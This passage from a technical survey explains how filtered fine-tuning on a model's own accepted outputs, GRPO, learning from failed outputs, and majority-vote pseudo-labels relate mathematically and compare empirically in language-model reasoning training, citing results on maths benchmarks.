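$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]
=\frac{1}{p_\theta(x)}\sum_y a(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)
=\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)}
=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$$

Because $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, the expected gradient from imitating accepted rollouts equals the gradient of the logarithm of the pass rate, so imitating them raises the pass rate. Wang and colleagues also derive this identity. It holds exactly only at the weights that generated the rollouts, because after the first update the examples come from a slightly outdated policy.

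A policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1 follows $\nabla p$, the gradient of the pass rate, instead of $\nabla\log p$. The two directions agree on any single prompt, but the logarithm multiplies the gradient by $1/p$, which gives hard prompts more weight. Whether a filter applies this extra weight depends on how the trainer assembles the data. If every prompt contributes the same number of accepted rollouts, the objective is the average of $\log p$. If the trainer pools all accepted rollouts, each prompt contributes in proportion to $p$, which cancels the factor $1/p$ and makes the objective the average pass rate. Capping the number of accepted rollouts per prompt therefore changes the objective as well as the size of the dataset. Removing duplicates also changes the objective, because it reduces the weight of the solutions the model produces most often.

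The eight-rollout example shows how this update affects wrong responses. Suppose these eight responses are the only possible ones, each has probability 1/8, and the model has a separate adjustable score for each. The gradient of $\log p$ is then $1/3-1/8\approx+0.21$ for each of the three correct responses and $-1/8$ for each of the five wrong ones. The wrong responses lose probability even though none of them appears in the data, because the probabilities must sum to 1. In a real network, responses share weights, so training on a correct solution can also make a wrong solution with similar wording more likely, and the filter has no direct way to prevent this.

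#### The link to expectation-maximisation

Repeated filtering is an instance of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here, we know that a response passed the test, but which response it was is hidden. The expectation step finds $q$, the probability of each response given a pass, which sampling and filtering approximate. The maximisation step changes the weights to make responses from $q$ more probable. The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximisation.

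If $q_{\text{old}}$ and $q_{\text{new}}$ are the accepted distributions before and after an update, then

$$\log p_{\text{new}}-\log p_{\text{old}}
=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right]
+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\text{old}}\,\|\,q_{\text{new}})$$

Because a KL divergence is never negative, an update that raises the average log-probability of accepted responses must raise the log of the pass rate on that prompt by at least as much. This guarantee assumes the exact distribution of accepted responses, $q$, but a real round has only a few samples from it. The guarantee also does not cover new prompts or errors in the test. If the test accepts bad reasoning, the pass rate can rise while true performance falls.

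Shenfeld and colleagues describe rejection sampling and fine-tuning geometrically. They prove that rejection sampling produces the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the current policy among all those whose every response passes the test. Fine-tuning then fits the network to that distribution as closely as it can. This supports their explanation of why models that learn from their own accepted rollouts forget little. However, their proof that repeating the two steps leads to the closest successful policy assumes a simpler family of models than neural networks.

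#### Filtering as a lower bound on reward

Real training takes many steps on one batch, so a second argument asks what those later steps achieve. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the expected reward, which for a pass-or-fail test is the pass rate. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that generated the batch, $p_0$ its pass rate and $q_0$ its accepted distribution. Rewriting the new policy's pass rate in terms of the old samples gives

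$$p_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[u(y)\,a(x,y)\big],\qquad u(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Because $u\ge 1+\log u$ for every positive $u$, it follows that

$$p_\theta(x)\ \ge\ p_0(x)\Big(1+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_0}\big[\log u(y)\big]\Big)$$

Apart from constants, the right-hand side is the supervised fine-tuning objective on the accepted rollouts, so fine-tuning on them raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound equals the true pass rate at the start, when $u=1$, and the gap between them usually grows as training moves the policy away from $\pi_0$. In the eight-rollout example, the bound starts at 3/8. If training raises the probability of each correct response from 1/8 to 1/3, the true pass rate is 1, but the bound is only $\tfrac{3}{8}(1+\log\tfrac{8}{3})\approx0.74$.

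The gap is a theoretical reason to sample again before the policy has moved far. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the same advice for a different reason. Training only on successes favors policies close to the one that generated them, which limits how much the policy can improve from a single batch.

Qin and Springenberg propose tightening the lower bound by giving more weight to examples that are more likely under the current policy. Their weighted version outperformed plain fine-tuning on the same curated data and scored 66.7% on AIME 2024. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) later tested it on rejection-sampled data and found a smaller benefit, with an average of 31.9% across five maths benchmarks compared with 30.3% for plain fine-tuning. That paper advocates a competing method, so its settings may not favour the weighted version.

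Weighting can also make training unstable, since the examples with the most weight gain probability and then receive still more weight. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), by Zhu, Su and colleagues, weighting alone lowered LLaMA-2-7B's average on three medical benchmarks from 31.4% to 29.2%, while weighting with a KL penalty raised it to 42.0%. Those experiments used an existing medical dataset, whose examples are less like the model's usual output than its own rollouts would be. Resampling is a simpler remedy than weighting when a loop can generate new rollouts with little compute.

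### Diversity and the forward KL divergence

Two policies can have the same pass rate and still differ in how varied their correct solutions are. In the eight-rollout example, one policy might give each of the three correct responses a probability of 1/3, while another gives 98% to one and 1% to each of the others. Both always pass, so a pure 0/1 reward scores them equally. The fine-tuning objective is much higher for the even policy, with a floor of about 0.74 compared with 0.001 for the lopsided one.

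The preference arises because fine-tuning on samples from a fixed $q$ minimises the forward KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

This quantity is very large when the policy gives almost no probability to a response that is common under $q$, so minimising it pushes the policy to cover every accepted solution. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,q)$, averages over the policy's own responses. It penalises responses that $q$ excludes, but does little to keep the policy from losing some of the correct ones.

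In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) use this difference to explain why reinforcement learning often makes a model more accurate but less varied. Building on earlier work, they show that maximising a 0/1 reward with a KL penalty amounts to minimising the reverse divergence to a softened version of the filtered distribution. As the penalty's weight approaches zero, that target approaches the $q$ that a filter uses. In that limit, filtering and reinforcement learning would share a target and differ in how they approximate it.

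They tested this explanation with $\alpha$-DPG, a training method whose objective approaches the forward divergence when $\alpha$ is near 0 and the reverse when it is near 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 theorems in Lean, whose proof checker determined exactly whether each proof was correct, and then tested it on 200 new theorems. GRPO without a KL penalty raised pass@1 well above that of the starting model, but the starting model caught up by 16 attempts per theorem and did better with more. With $\alpha=0.999$, $\alpha$-DPG behaved much like GRPO. With $\alpha=0.25$, it had the highest pass@256 of all the methods and still beat the starting model on pass@1.

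The losses were mostly on hard theorems. GRPO and the $\alpha=0.999$ version made many theorems of medium difficulty easy, but failed in 256 attempts to solve a number of others that the starting model could solve. The $\alpha=0.25$ version lost only three theorems this way, but made fewer easy. Models whose proofs drew on a wider range of earlier lemmas also tended to have higher pass@256 and lower pass@1.

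Rejection-sampling fine-tuning corresponds to the forward end of this scale when all the samples come from the base model. Kruszewski and colleagues instead tested $\alpha$-DPG, which samples from the policy as it changes, on one model and one kind of task. Their results support the direction of the effect but do not measure its size for an ordinary filter.

Filtering can still reduce variety when samples are small. Repeated filtering with the exact $q$ would leave the relative probabilities of the correct responses unchanged. But a solution that makes up 1% of the accepted distribution is missing from a batch of eight accepted rollouts 92% of the time. Fine-tuning then shifts probability towards the solutions that did appear, and the next round samples from the narrower policy. Removing duplicates counters this drift by giving common solutions less weight, but it cannot restore a solution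 that no rollout contained.

### Rejection sampling in large training pipelines

Filtering tends to perform worse than reinforcement learning when used as a complete training method. *Agent Q* (2024), which trains web-browsing agents, groups STaR, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and the ReST methods together and reports that they usually do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning. Large pipelines mostly use rejection sampling as one stage among several. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still gives it a chapter among the core optimisation stages, alongside reward models, reinforcement learning and direct preference methods.

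DeepSeek-R1's developers used rejection sampling between two rounds of reinforcement learning. After the first round, they sampled several responses per prompt from the trained model and kept the correct ones. They also removed responses that mixed languages or were hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing. They fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set and then began the second round of reinforcement learning.

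Training a fresh copy of the base model on the filtered outputs transfers what the model learned in the first round. The filter can also enforce requirements, such as readability, that the earlier reward did not fully capture, because researchers can add a test without deciding how many points each requirement is worth.

Fine-tuning also often prepares a model for its first round of reinforcement learning. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, describes fine-tuning the agent on successful runs from a stronger model or repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own runs. Either way, reinforcement learning then starts from a policy that succeeds often enough to earn some rewards.

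The checkpoint with the highest accuracy after fine-tuning may not be the best one for this purpose. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B but skipped the examples whose probability had already risen most. This often raised pass@16, by up to 16.8 points on programming and 3.1 points on maths. After a later GRPO run, pass@1 was up to 3.9 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

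The training examples in that study came from existing datasets. A model already assigns fairly high probability to its own accepted rollouts, so the benefit of training on those could be different. The result still suggests comparing filtering settings by pass@k at the group size that GRPO will use, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce in a group with no successes.

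## Binary rewards: what the failed outputs add

A filter with an answer key trains on only three of the eight rollouts in the earlier maths example. If the same pass-or-fail judgement enters training as a reward, all eight rollouts change the policy. The correct ones earn 1 and the wrong ones earn 0, which gives the group a mean reward of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. GRPO then computes these advantages:

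$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1-0.375}{0.484}\approx+1.29,\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{0-0.375}{0.484}\approx-0.77$$

The update raises the probability of each correct rollout and lowers that of each wrong one. For a group in which a share $p$ of the rollouts passes, the general formulas are

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The rarer outcome gets an advantage of larger magnitude. If only one of the eight rollouts is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If only one is wrong, it gets −2.65 and each success gets +0.38.

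A vote or a judge could also supply the binary rewards, but the main experiments on failed outputs use an answer key or an exact checker, which keeps labelling errors out of the comparison.

### How much each prompt counts

A filter and a 0/1 reward also divide the training effort differently between easy and hard prompts.

Suppose a method multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$ by $b$ for a correct response and by $a$ for a wrong one. Probabilities sum to 1, so whatever the correct responses gain together, the wrong ones lose. The expected update is therefore

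$$b\,\nabla p+a\,(-\nabla p)=(b-a)\,\nabla p$$

Only the gap between the two coefficients matters. Davis and Recht (2025) derive a more general version of this result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and use it to work out what several algorithms maximise. Plain policy gradient with a 0/1 reward has a gap of 1. GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation, which makes the gap $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A filter that keeps the same number of rollouts for every prompt follows $\nabla\log p = \nabla p/p$, so its gap is $1/p$.

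| Method | Maximises | Weight on $\nabla p$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter, equal numbers kept | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.33 | 2 | 2.5 |

The filter gives the hard prompt eight times the weight of the easy one, while GRPO gives it only a third more. GRPO's weight rises again on prompts the model almost always solves. At $p=0.99$ it is about 10, compared with 1 for the filter.

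These weights multiply $\nabla p$, which tends to shrink when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. If the pass rate were a logistic function of a single adjustable score, $\nabla p$ would be $p(1-p)$. The product would then be $1-p$ for the filter, which is largest on the hardest prompts, and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO, which is largest at a pass rate of one half.

Small groups weaken the emphasis on hard prompts, because neither method makes an update from a group with no successes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that averaging over the successes among $N$ rollouts amounts to a weight of $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$ instead of $1/p$. With eight rollouts, the weight at $p=0.1$ is 5.7 instead of 10, and at $p=0.01$ it is 7.7 instead of 100. Drawing more rollouts therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise.

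The same paper shows that a method can use failures and still optimize almost exactly the same objective as filtering. The method subtracts the average gradient over all rollouts from the average over the successes. In the eight-rollout example, the resulting coefficients match the gradient of $\log p$ worked out earlier. The subtracted term has an expected value of zero, so it mainly reduces noise.

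It is unclear whether the weighting matters in practice. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports better results than GRPO on every model and task tested, with up to 20 times better efficiency when users sample repeatedly from the trained model. *ANCORA* (2026), a study of models that set their own training problems, reports no large or consistent difference between this weighting and GRPO's, although its early runs were not a controlled comparison. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer either weighting to the plain pass rate. A flexible enough model would reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt under all three objectives, so for such a model the choice affects only the course of training.

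### Filtering compared with GRPO, PPO and DPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, ran the most direct comparison of filtering and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 860,000 maths problems with known answers. Each iteration drew 1,024 problems and sampled four responses to each from the current policy for both RAFT and GRPO. They tuned the settings of every algorithm and measured avg@16 on three maths benchmarks: MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The averages were:

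| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT here means fine-tuning only on the correct responses. RAFT++ adds two corrections from PPO, importance sampling and clipping, which help because the trainer takes several steps on each batch. Importance sampling multiplies a token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping stops the update once that ratio exceeds a ceiling. Importance sampling without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, which suggests that a few very large updates cause much of the drop in performance.

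RAFT++ scored 0.2 points below GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 points below it on the Llama model. A filter can therefore come close to GRPO if it keeps sampling from the current policy and limits the size of its updates.

RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. By then its entropy had dropped much more quickly than GRPO's, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the loss of variety in its samples. On the Llama model, they raised the clipping ceiling from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets a token gain more probability before its update stops. Entropy stayed higher and late performance improved, so part of the disadvantage of training only on successes can be fixed without using failures.

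Using failed responses did not automatically improve training. Reinforce, the plain policy gradient, used a reward of +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, and on the Llama model it did worse than either version of RAFT. When all four responses to a prompt were wrong, it lowered the probability of all four without raising that of any particular alternative. Removing these prompts produced the largest improvement in the Llama ablations. Neither removing prompts with only correct responses nor dividing rewards by their standard deviation helped much. Reinforce-Rej removes prompts whose responses are all wrong or all correct and keeps the rewards of +1 and −1 for the rest.

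Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO outperforms Reinforce mainly because it ignores prompts whose responses are all wrong. Another of their ablations complicates this explanation. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives every response in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, yet this change alone did not raise the training reward.

#### A filter that samples only once

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, found a much wider gap with a filter that took all its samples from the starting model. The task was to apply a series of operations to a range of integers and report a single number, which a program could check exactly. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 problems of mixed difficulty and gave each method 19,200 rollouts. The filter drew 192 per problem before training, while GRPO sampled from the current policy at each of its 300 steps. Chaudhry tuned the filter's settings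 but used a single existing recipe for GRPO.

On 300 test problems, accuracy rose from 67.3% before training to 69.6% with the filter and 78.8% with GRPO. When GRPO received random rewards, accuracy fell to 47.7%, so its gain depended on correct rewards.

Chaudhry also trained on the 73 problems that the starting model solved in some but not all of eight attempts. The one-off filter scored 66.9%, a filter that resampled over three rounds scored 70.1%, and GRPO scored 77.8%. Resampling closed about 30% of the gap between the one-off filter and GRPO. The rest could come from GRPO learning from failed outputs, but GRPO also refreshed its samples 100 times as often and used a higher learning rate and more rollouts on this set.

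The filter's data was also unbalanced because it kept every correct response. Only 595 of its 7,961 examples in the mixed set came from hard problems. Most of GRPO's gain was on hard test problems, where its accuracy rose from 29% to 58%. Keeping an equal number of responses per problem might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not test this.

The study is evidence against relying on one round of filtering with a small set of problems. It doesn't contradict Xiong and colleagues, whose filtering used new samples at every iteration and thousands of times as many problems. Both comparisons used models of at most seven billion parameters, so the size of the gap in much larger models is uncertain.

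#### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning with signs

Filtering and GRPO may perform similarly because their updates have almost the same form. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, point out that with binary rewards, all correct responses in a group have the same advantage value, and all wrong responses share another. GRPO therefore fine-tunes the model on the correct responses, as filtering does, but also lowers the probability of the wrong ones. The weights on both updates depend on the pass rate.

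To test how much those weights matter, they trained models with equal weights for successes and failures, and with either kind alone. All the versions sampled from the current policy. The accuracies for two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and Countdown were:

| Training signal | 0.5B, GSM8K | 0.5B, Countdown | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Successes and failures, equal weight | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |
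| Successes only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Failures only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |

On GSM8K, the differences were small. On Countdown, adding failures raised the larger model's score by 12 points but lowered the smaller model's by 6. GRPO's weights gave the larger model another 5.5 points. With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the equal-weight version scored 91.5%, compared with 92.1% for GRPO.

These results support the claim that GRPO with binary rewards has the form of signed fine-tuning, but they don't make the signs or weights irrelevant. Signed fine-tuning does more than filter outputs, because failed outputs enter the training objective with a minus sign.

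Penalizing wrong responses can also make them longer. Samineni and colleagues' implementation of GRPO divides a response's advantage evenly among its tokens, so each token in a long wrong response gets a smaller penalty than in a short one. In their Countdown run with the 1.5B model, wrong responses became much longer under GRPO and under the equal-weight version, but not when the model learned only from successes. Longer outputs during training are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

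### Learning from failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found a task on which a model could learn well even when training reinforced no correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight rollouts per problem. One run used only the correct responses in each batch, and another used only the wrong ones, making them less probable. The table gives the results on the MATH test problems, in per cent.

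| Training signal | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |
| Failures, with successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 |

With one attempt per problem, training only on successes came within about two points of GRPO, much as Xiong and colleagues found. The disadvantage was larger with repeated sampling. Given 256 attempts per problem, the model trained only on successes solved fewer problems than it had before training. Its entropy on the test problems fell quickly during training, but entropy stayed close to its starting level in the run on failures. Xiong and colleagues measured only average accuracy, so they could not have detected this kind of loss.

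Under the formula for the expected update, the two runs should not differ. Training on successes has $b=1$ and $a=0$, and training on failures has $b=0$ and $a=-1$, so the gap $b-a$ is 1 in both cases. But the formula averages over every response the model could write, and each batch contains only a few. Rewarding a sampled success takes probability from all other responses, including correct ones that were not sampled, while penalising a failure releases probability to the other responses.

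Zhu and colleagues work out where that probability goes at the level of single tokens. Each alternative to the penalised token gains in proportion to the probability it already has. In the eight-rollout example, suppose the model is about to write its final answer and gives probabilities of 4/8 to 12, 3/8 to 15 and 1/8 to 9. The score of each answer then changes as follows, up to a common factor:

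| Penalised answer | Change for 12 | Change for 15 (correct) | Change for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −4/8 | +3/8 | +1/8 |
| 9 | +4/8 | +3/8 | −7/8 |

Penalising 12 mostly raises the probability of the correct answer, 15. Penalising 9 raises the probability of 12 more than that of 15, because 12 is currently the model's most likely answer. Across all five wrong rollouts, 15 still gains the most, but only because the model already gave it a substantial probability.

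Learning from failures therefore depends on what the model can already do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the test problems before training, so its alternatives to a wrong answer were often good. The two small Qwen2.5 models in the Countdown experiments initially got almost no answers right, and training on failures alone left both at zero. Samineni and colleagues likewise suggest that harder tasks may need positive examples.

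A result with Qwen3-4B also fits this account. The model has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode off. Training on failures raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9% and close to the 94.5% it scored with thinking on. Training on successes alone did not improve its score. The penalties seem to have uncovered an ability the model already had.

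Failures can also be more reliable than successes. A program that fails a valid test is definitely wrong, but one that passes a weak set of tests may still contain an error. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses this by learning only from high-confidence rejections. The paper acknowledges the same limitation as in the token example, which is that a penalty identifies what to avoid but not which alternatives should become more likely.

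Some failures are probably more useful than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier evidence that near misses provide a much stronger signal than random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. A binary reward does not capture this difference, because a solution with one mistake in the last line gets the same 0 as nonsense.

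### Why old failures can destabilise training

Penalties are safest when the failures are sampled from the current policy. Once the model has nearly stopped producing a response, that response rarely appears in a batch, so it is rarely penalized. If the trainer keeps reusing an old batch, it keeps penalizing the same failures however unlikely they have become.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* shows why this can ruin a model. With a reward of −1 and a fixed batch, the objective includes $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for every failure $y$. This term is 4.6 when the response has a probability of 1 in 100 and 9.2 when it has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The optimiser can therefore always increase the objective by making an old failure less likely, even if this makes the rest of the model's behaviour worse. Imitating successes avoids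 this problem because the log of a probability cannot exceed zero.

The remedy is to multiply the update for each failed response by the ratio of the response's current probability to its original one, capped at 1. If a wrong response's probability falls from 1 in 8 to 1 in 800, its update shrinks to 1% of its former weight. Successful responses keep their full weight.

The paper tests this on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, using 16 solutions per training problem. Without the remedy, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs contained no readable answer. PPO stayed stable but soon stopped improving, because clipping kept most of the data from affecting training. Training on successes alone was also stable, but substantially less accurate than training with the tapered penalties.

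Accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH was highest when successes carried about 10–20% of the total weight. The best run by Zhu and colleagues had a similar balance. It gave successes one-tenth weight, which leaves them with about 15–25% of the total if 63–77% of rollouts are correct. The agreement is suggestive, but it comes from small models on maths problems they could already solve fairly often.

A trainer can also change the balance by selecting data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* tries sampling 64 solutions per problem, keeping only the first correct one and filling the batch with randomly chosen failures. This reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. The method worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, when correct solutions were scarce and each was worth keeping.

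### Forgetting in online and offline training

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods and found that penalising failures made little difference to how much a model forgot of its other skills. They present this as evidence against Lai and colleagues, who credited negative examples with reducing forgetting.

Their explanation is that online training, which samples from the current policy, tends to find a solution close to the starting model. They measured this distance as the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models.

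In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the effect of distance from the original model separately from that of the training method. They calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original model's predictions and used supervised fine-tuning on those labels. The resulting network forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. A filter could therefore protect old skills as well as GRPO does if its examples keep the model close to where it started.

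How often the filter must resample is less certain. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that generating data only from the initial policy is not enough to prevent forgetting, but that generating new samples every epoch (a full pass through the training prompts) can reduce it substantially. This suggests that a filter can reduce forgetting without new rollouts at every step.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) questions whether the source of the samples is the main cause of forgetting. It trains Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to imitate stronger ones, varying the source of the samples separately from the learning rate. The learning rate governed forgetting, and the source of the samples did not necessarily play a central role. This result may not carry over to a self-improvement loop, where a model learns from its own rollouts instead of imitating a stronger model. It could also fit the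 distance explanation, since a higher learning rate can move a model further from its starting point. A comparison of filtering and GRPO that uses different learning rates, as Chaudhry's did, therefore cannot show that the reward alone caused a difference in forgetting.

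## Majority voting: choosing a label without an answer key

Most of the filters and rewards described so far depend on an answer key or an exact checker. Majority voting needs neither. The model answers each prompt several times, and training treats the most frequent answer as correct. One round of labelling works as follows:

1. Sample $m$ rollouts for each prompt from the current policy.
2. Extract the final answer from each rollout, for example the number after "The answer is", and set aside rollouts with no readable answer.
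3. Merge answers that mean the same thing, such as 1/2 and 0.5.
4. Count the rollouts behind each answer and make the most frequent one the pseudo-label, using a fixed rule to break ties.
5. Drop the prompt if too few rollouts agree with the pseudo-label.

If $n_a$ is the number of rollouts that end in answer $a$, the pseudo-label $\hat a$ and its vote share $\kappa$ are

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\, n_a,\qquad \kappa=\frac{n_{\hat a}}{m}$$

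Skipping the merging step can change the winner. If three of eight rollouts end in 2, three in 1/2 and two in 0.5, then 2 and 1/2 tie without merging, but 1/2 wins five votes to three after merging. Requiring more than half the votes rules out ties, whereas requiring at least half still allows a four–four tie.

The pseudo-label can then take the place of an answer key in a filter, a 0/1 reward or a set of preference pairs.

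### From a decoding method to a training signal

Voting began as a way to get better answers from a model without training it. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each problem from Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model and took the most frequent answer. This method, which they called self-consistency, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% with a single greedy answer to 74.4%. They reasoned that a problem often has several valid routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers.

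The benefit of voting depended on the model. On GSM8K, it raised LaMDA-137B's score from 17.1% to 27.7%, but the 20-billion-parameter UL2's only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a yes-or-no task about coin flips, UL2 was guessing, and voting barely changed its score, from 50.4% to 50.5%. The benefit also depended on variety in the reasoning. When LaMDA wrote only equations, voting raised its score from 5.0% to just 6.5%, which Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute to the short equations leaving less room for the samples to differ.

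They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole response, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1%, about the same as with equal votes, because it gave its solutions very similar probabilities. In a test with a GPT-3 model, choosing the most probable response helped much less than voting. Agreement on the final answer therefore provided information missing from these probabilities.

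In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used the majority vote to filter training data, a method that later papers call LMSI. They sampled 32 solutions per question from PaLM-540B and kept every solution that ended in the majority answer. They turned each of these into four training examples, with or without worked examples in the prompt, and with either the full reasoning or only the answer as the target. They then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent on six sets of questions, after separate training on each.

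| Questions | One answer, before | One answer, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 56.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 70.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 85.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 86.4 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 (logical relations) | 58.9 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 (logical relations) | 60.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 67.9 |

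On GSM8K, a single answer after training was almost as accurate as a 32-way vote before training, which is what sharpening predicts. The vote also became more accurate, so sampling multiple answers still helped after training.

Much of the benefit came from including the reasoning in the training examples. Single-answer accuracy on GSM8K rose to 73.5% with the reasoning, but only to 61.6% with the answers alone. It was 66.2% when the model trained on questions it had generated from ten real ones. A model trained on all six sets together also improved on six other sets, for example from 35.8% to 39.0% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. Its largest gains were on tests of logical relations, which closely resembled part of the training data.

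Huang, Gu and colleagues found that majority answers with more votes were more often correct on GSM8K's training questions. This limited the damage from wrong labels, because their filter kept every solution that agreed with the majority and so gave less weight to doubtful labels, even without a threshold. For example, a question with 30 agreeing solutions out of 32 contributed 30 solutions, while one with 8 contributed 8.

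*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) later repeated vote-filtered fine-tuning on a much smaller model, Llama-3 8B, as a baseline for its own preference-based method, ScPO. Single-answer accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.2% to 53.5% after the first round and 56.7% after the second. The accuracy of an eight-way vote rose from 51.8% to 63.9%, then slipped to 62.6%. The vote's lead over a single answer shrank from more than ten points to about six, so the model had less to learn from the vote in another round.

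### Why more votes cannot repair a wrong majority

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes of a wrong pseudo-label. The policy's most likely answer may be wrong, or the sampled answers may happen to favour a less likely one. Their analysis assumes two possible answers, independent rollouts and an odd number of votes.

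Let $\rho$ be the probability that one rollout gives the correct answer to a particular prompt. Let $B$ be 1 if the policy's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V_m$ be the probability that a vote among $m$ rollouts picks an answer other than the most likely one. The probability $U_m$ that the pseudo-label is wrong is then exactly

$$U_m=(1-B)\,V_m+B\,(1-V_m)=B+(1-2B)\,V_m$$

If the most likely answer is right, the label is wrong only when sampling overturns it. If the most likely answer is wrong, the label is right only when sampling overturns it. More votes make such upsets rarer in both cases:

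$$V_m\le\exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)$$

The effect of more votes therefore depends on whether $\rho$ is above or below one half. The table shows how often the pseudo-label is correct for two prompts.

| Votes | $\rho=0.6$ | $\rho=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 65 | 95% | 5% |

If a training set contained equal numbers of these two kinds of prompt, half its labels would be correct whether each prompt got 1, 9 or 65 votes. In general, as the number of votes grows, the share of wrong labels approaches the share of prompts on which the most likely answer is wrong. Adding more prompts in the same mix does not reduce that share either.

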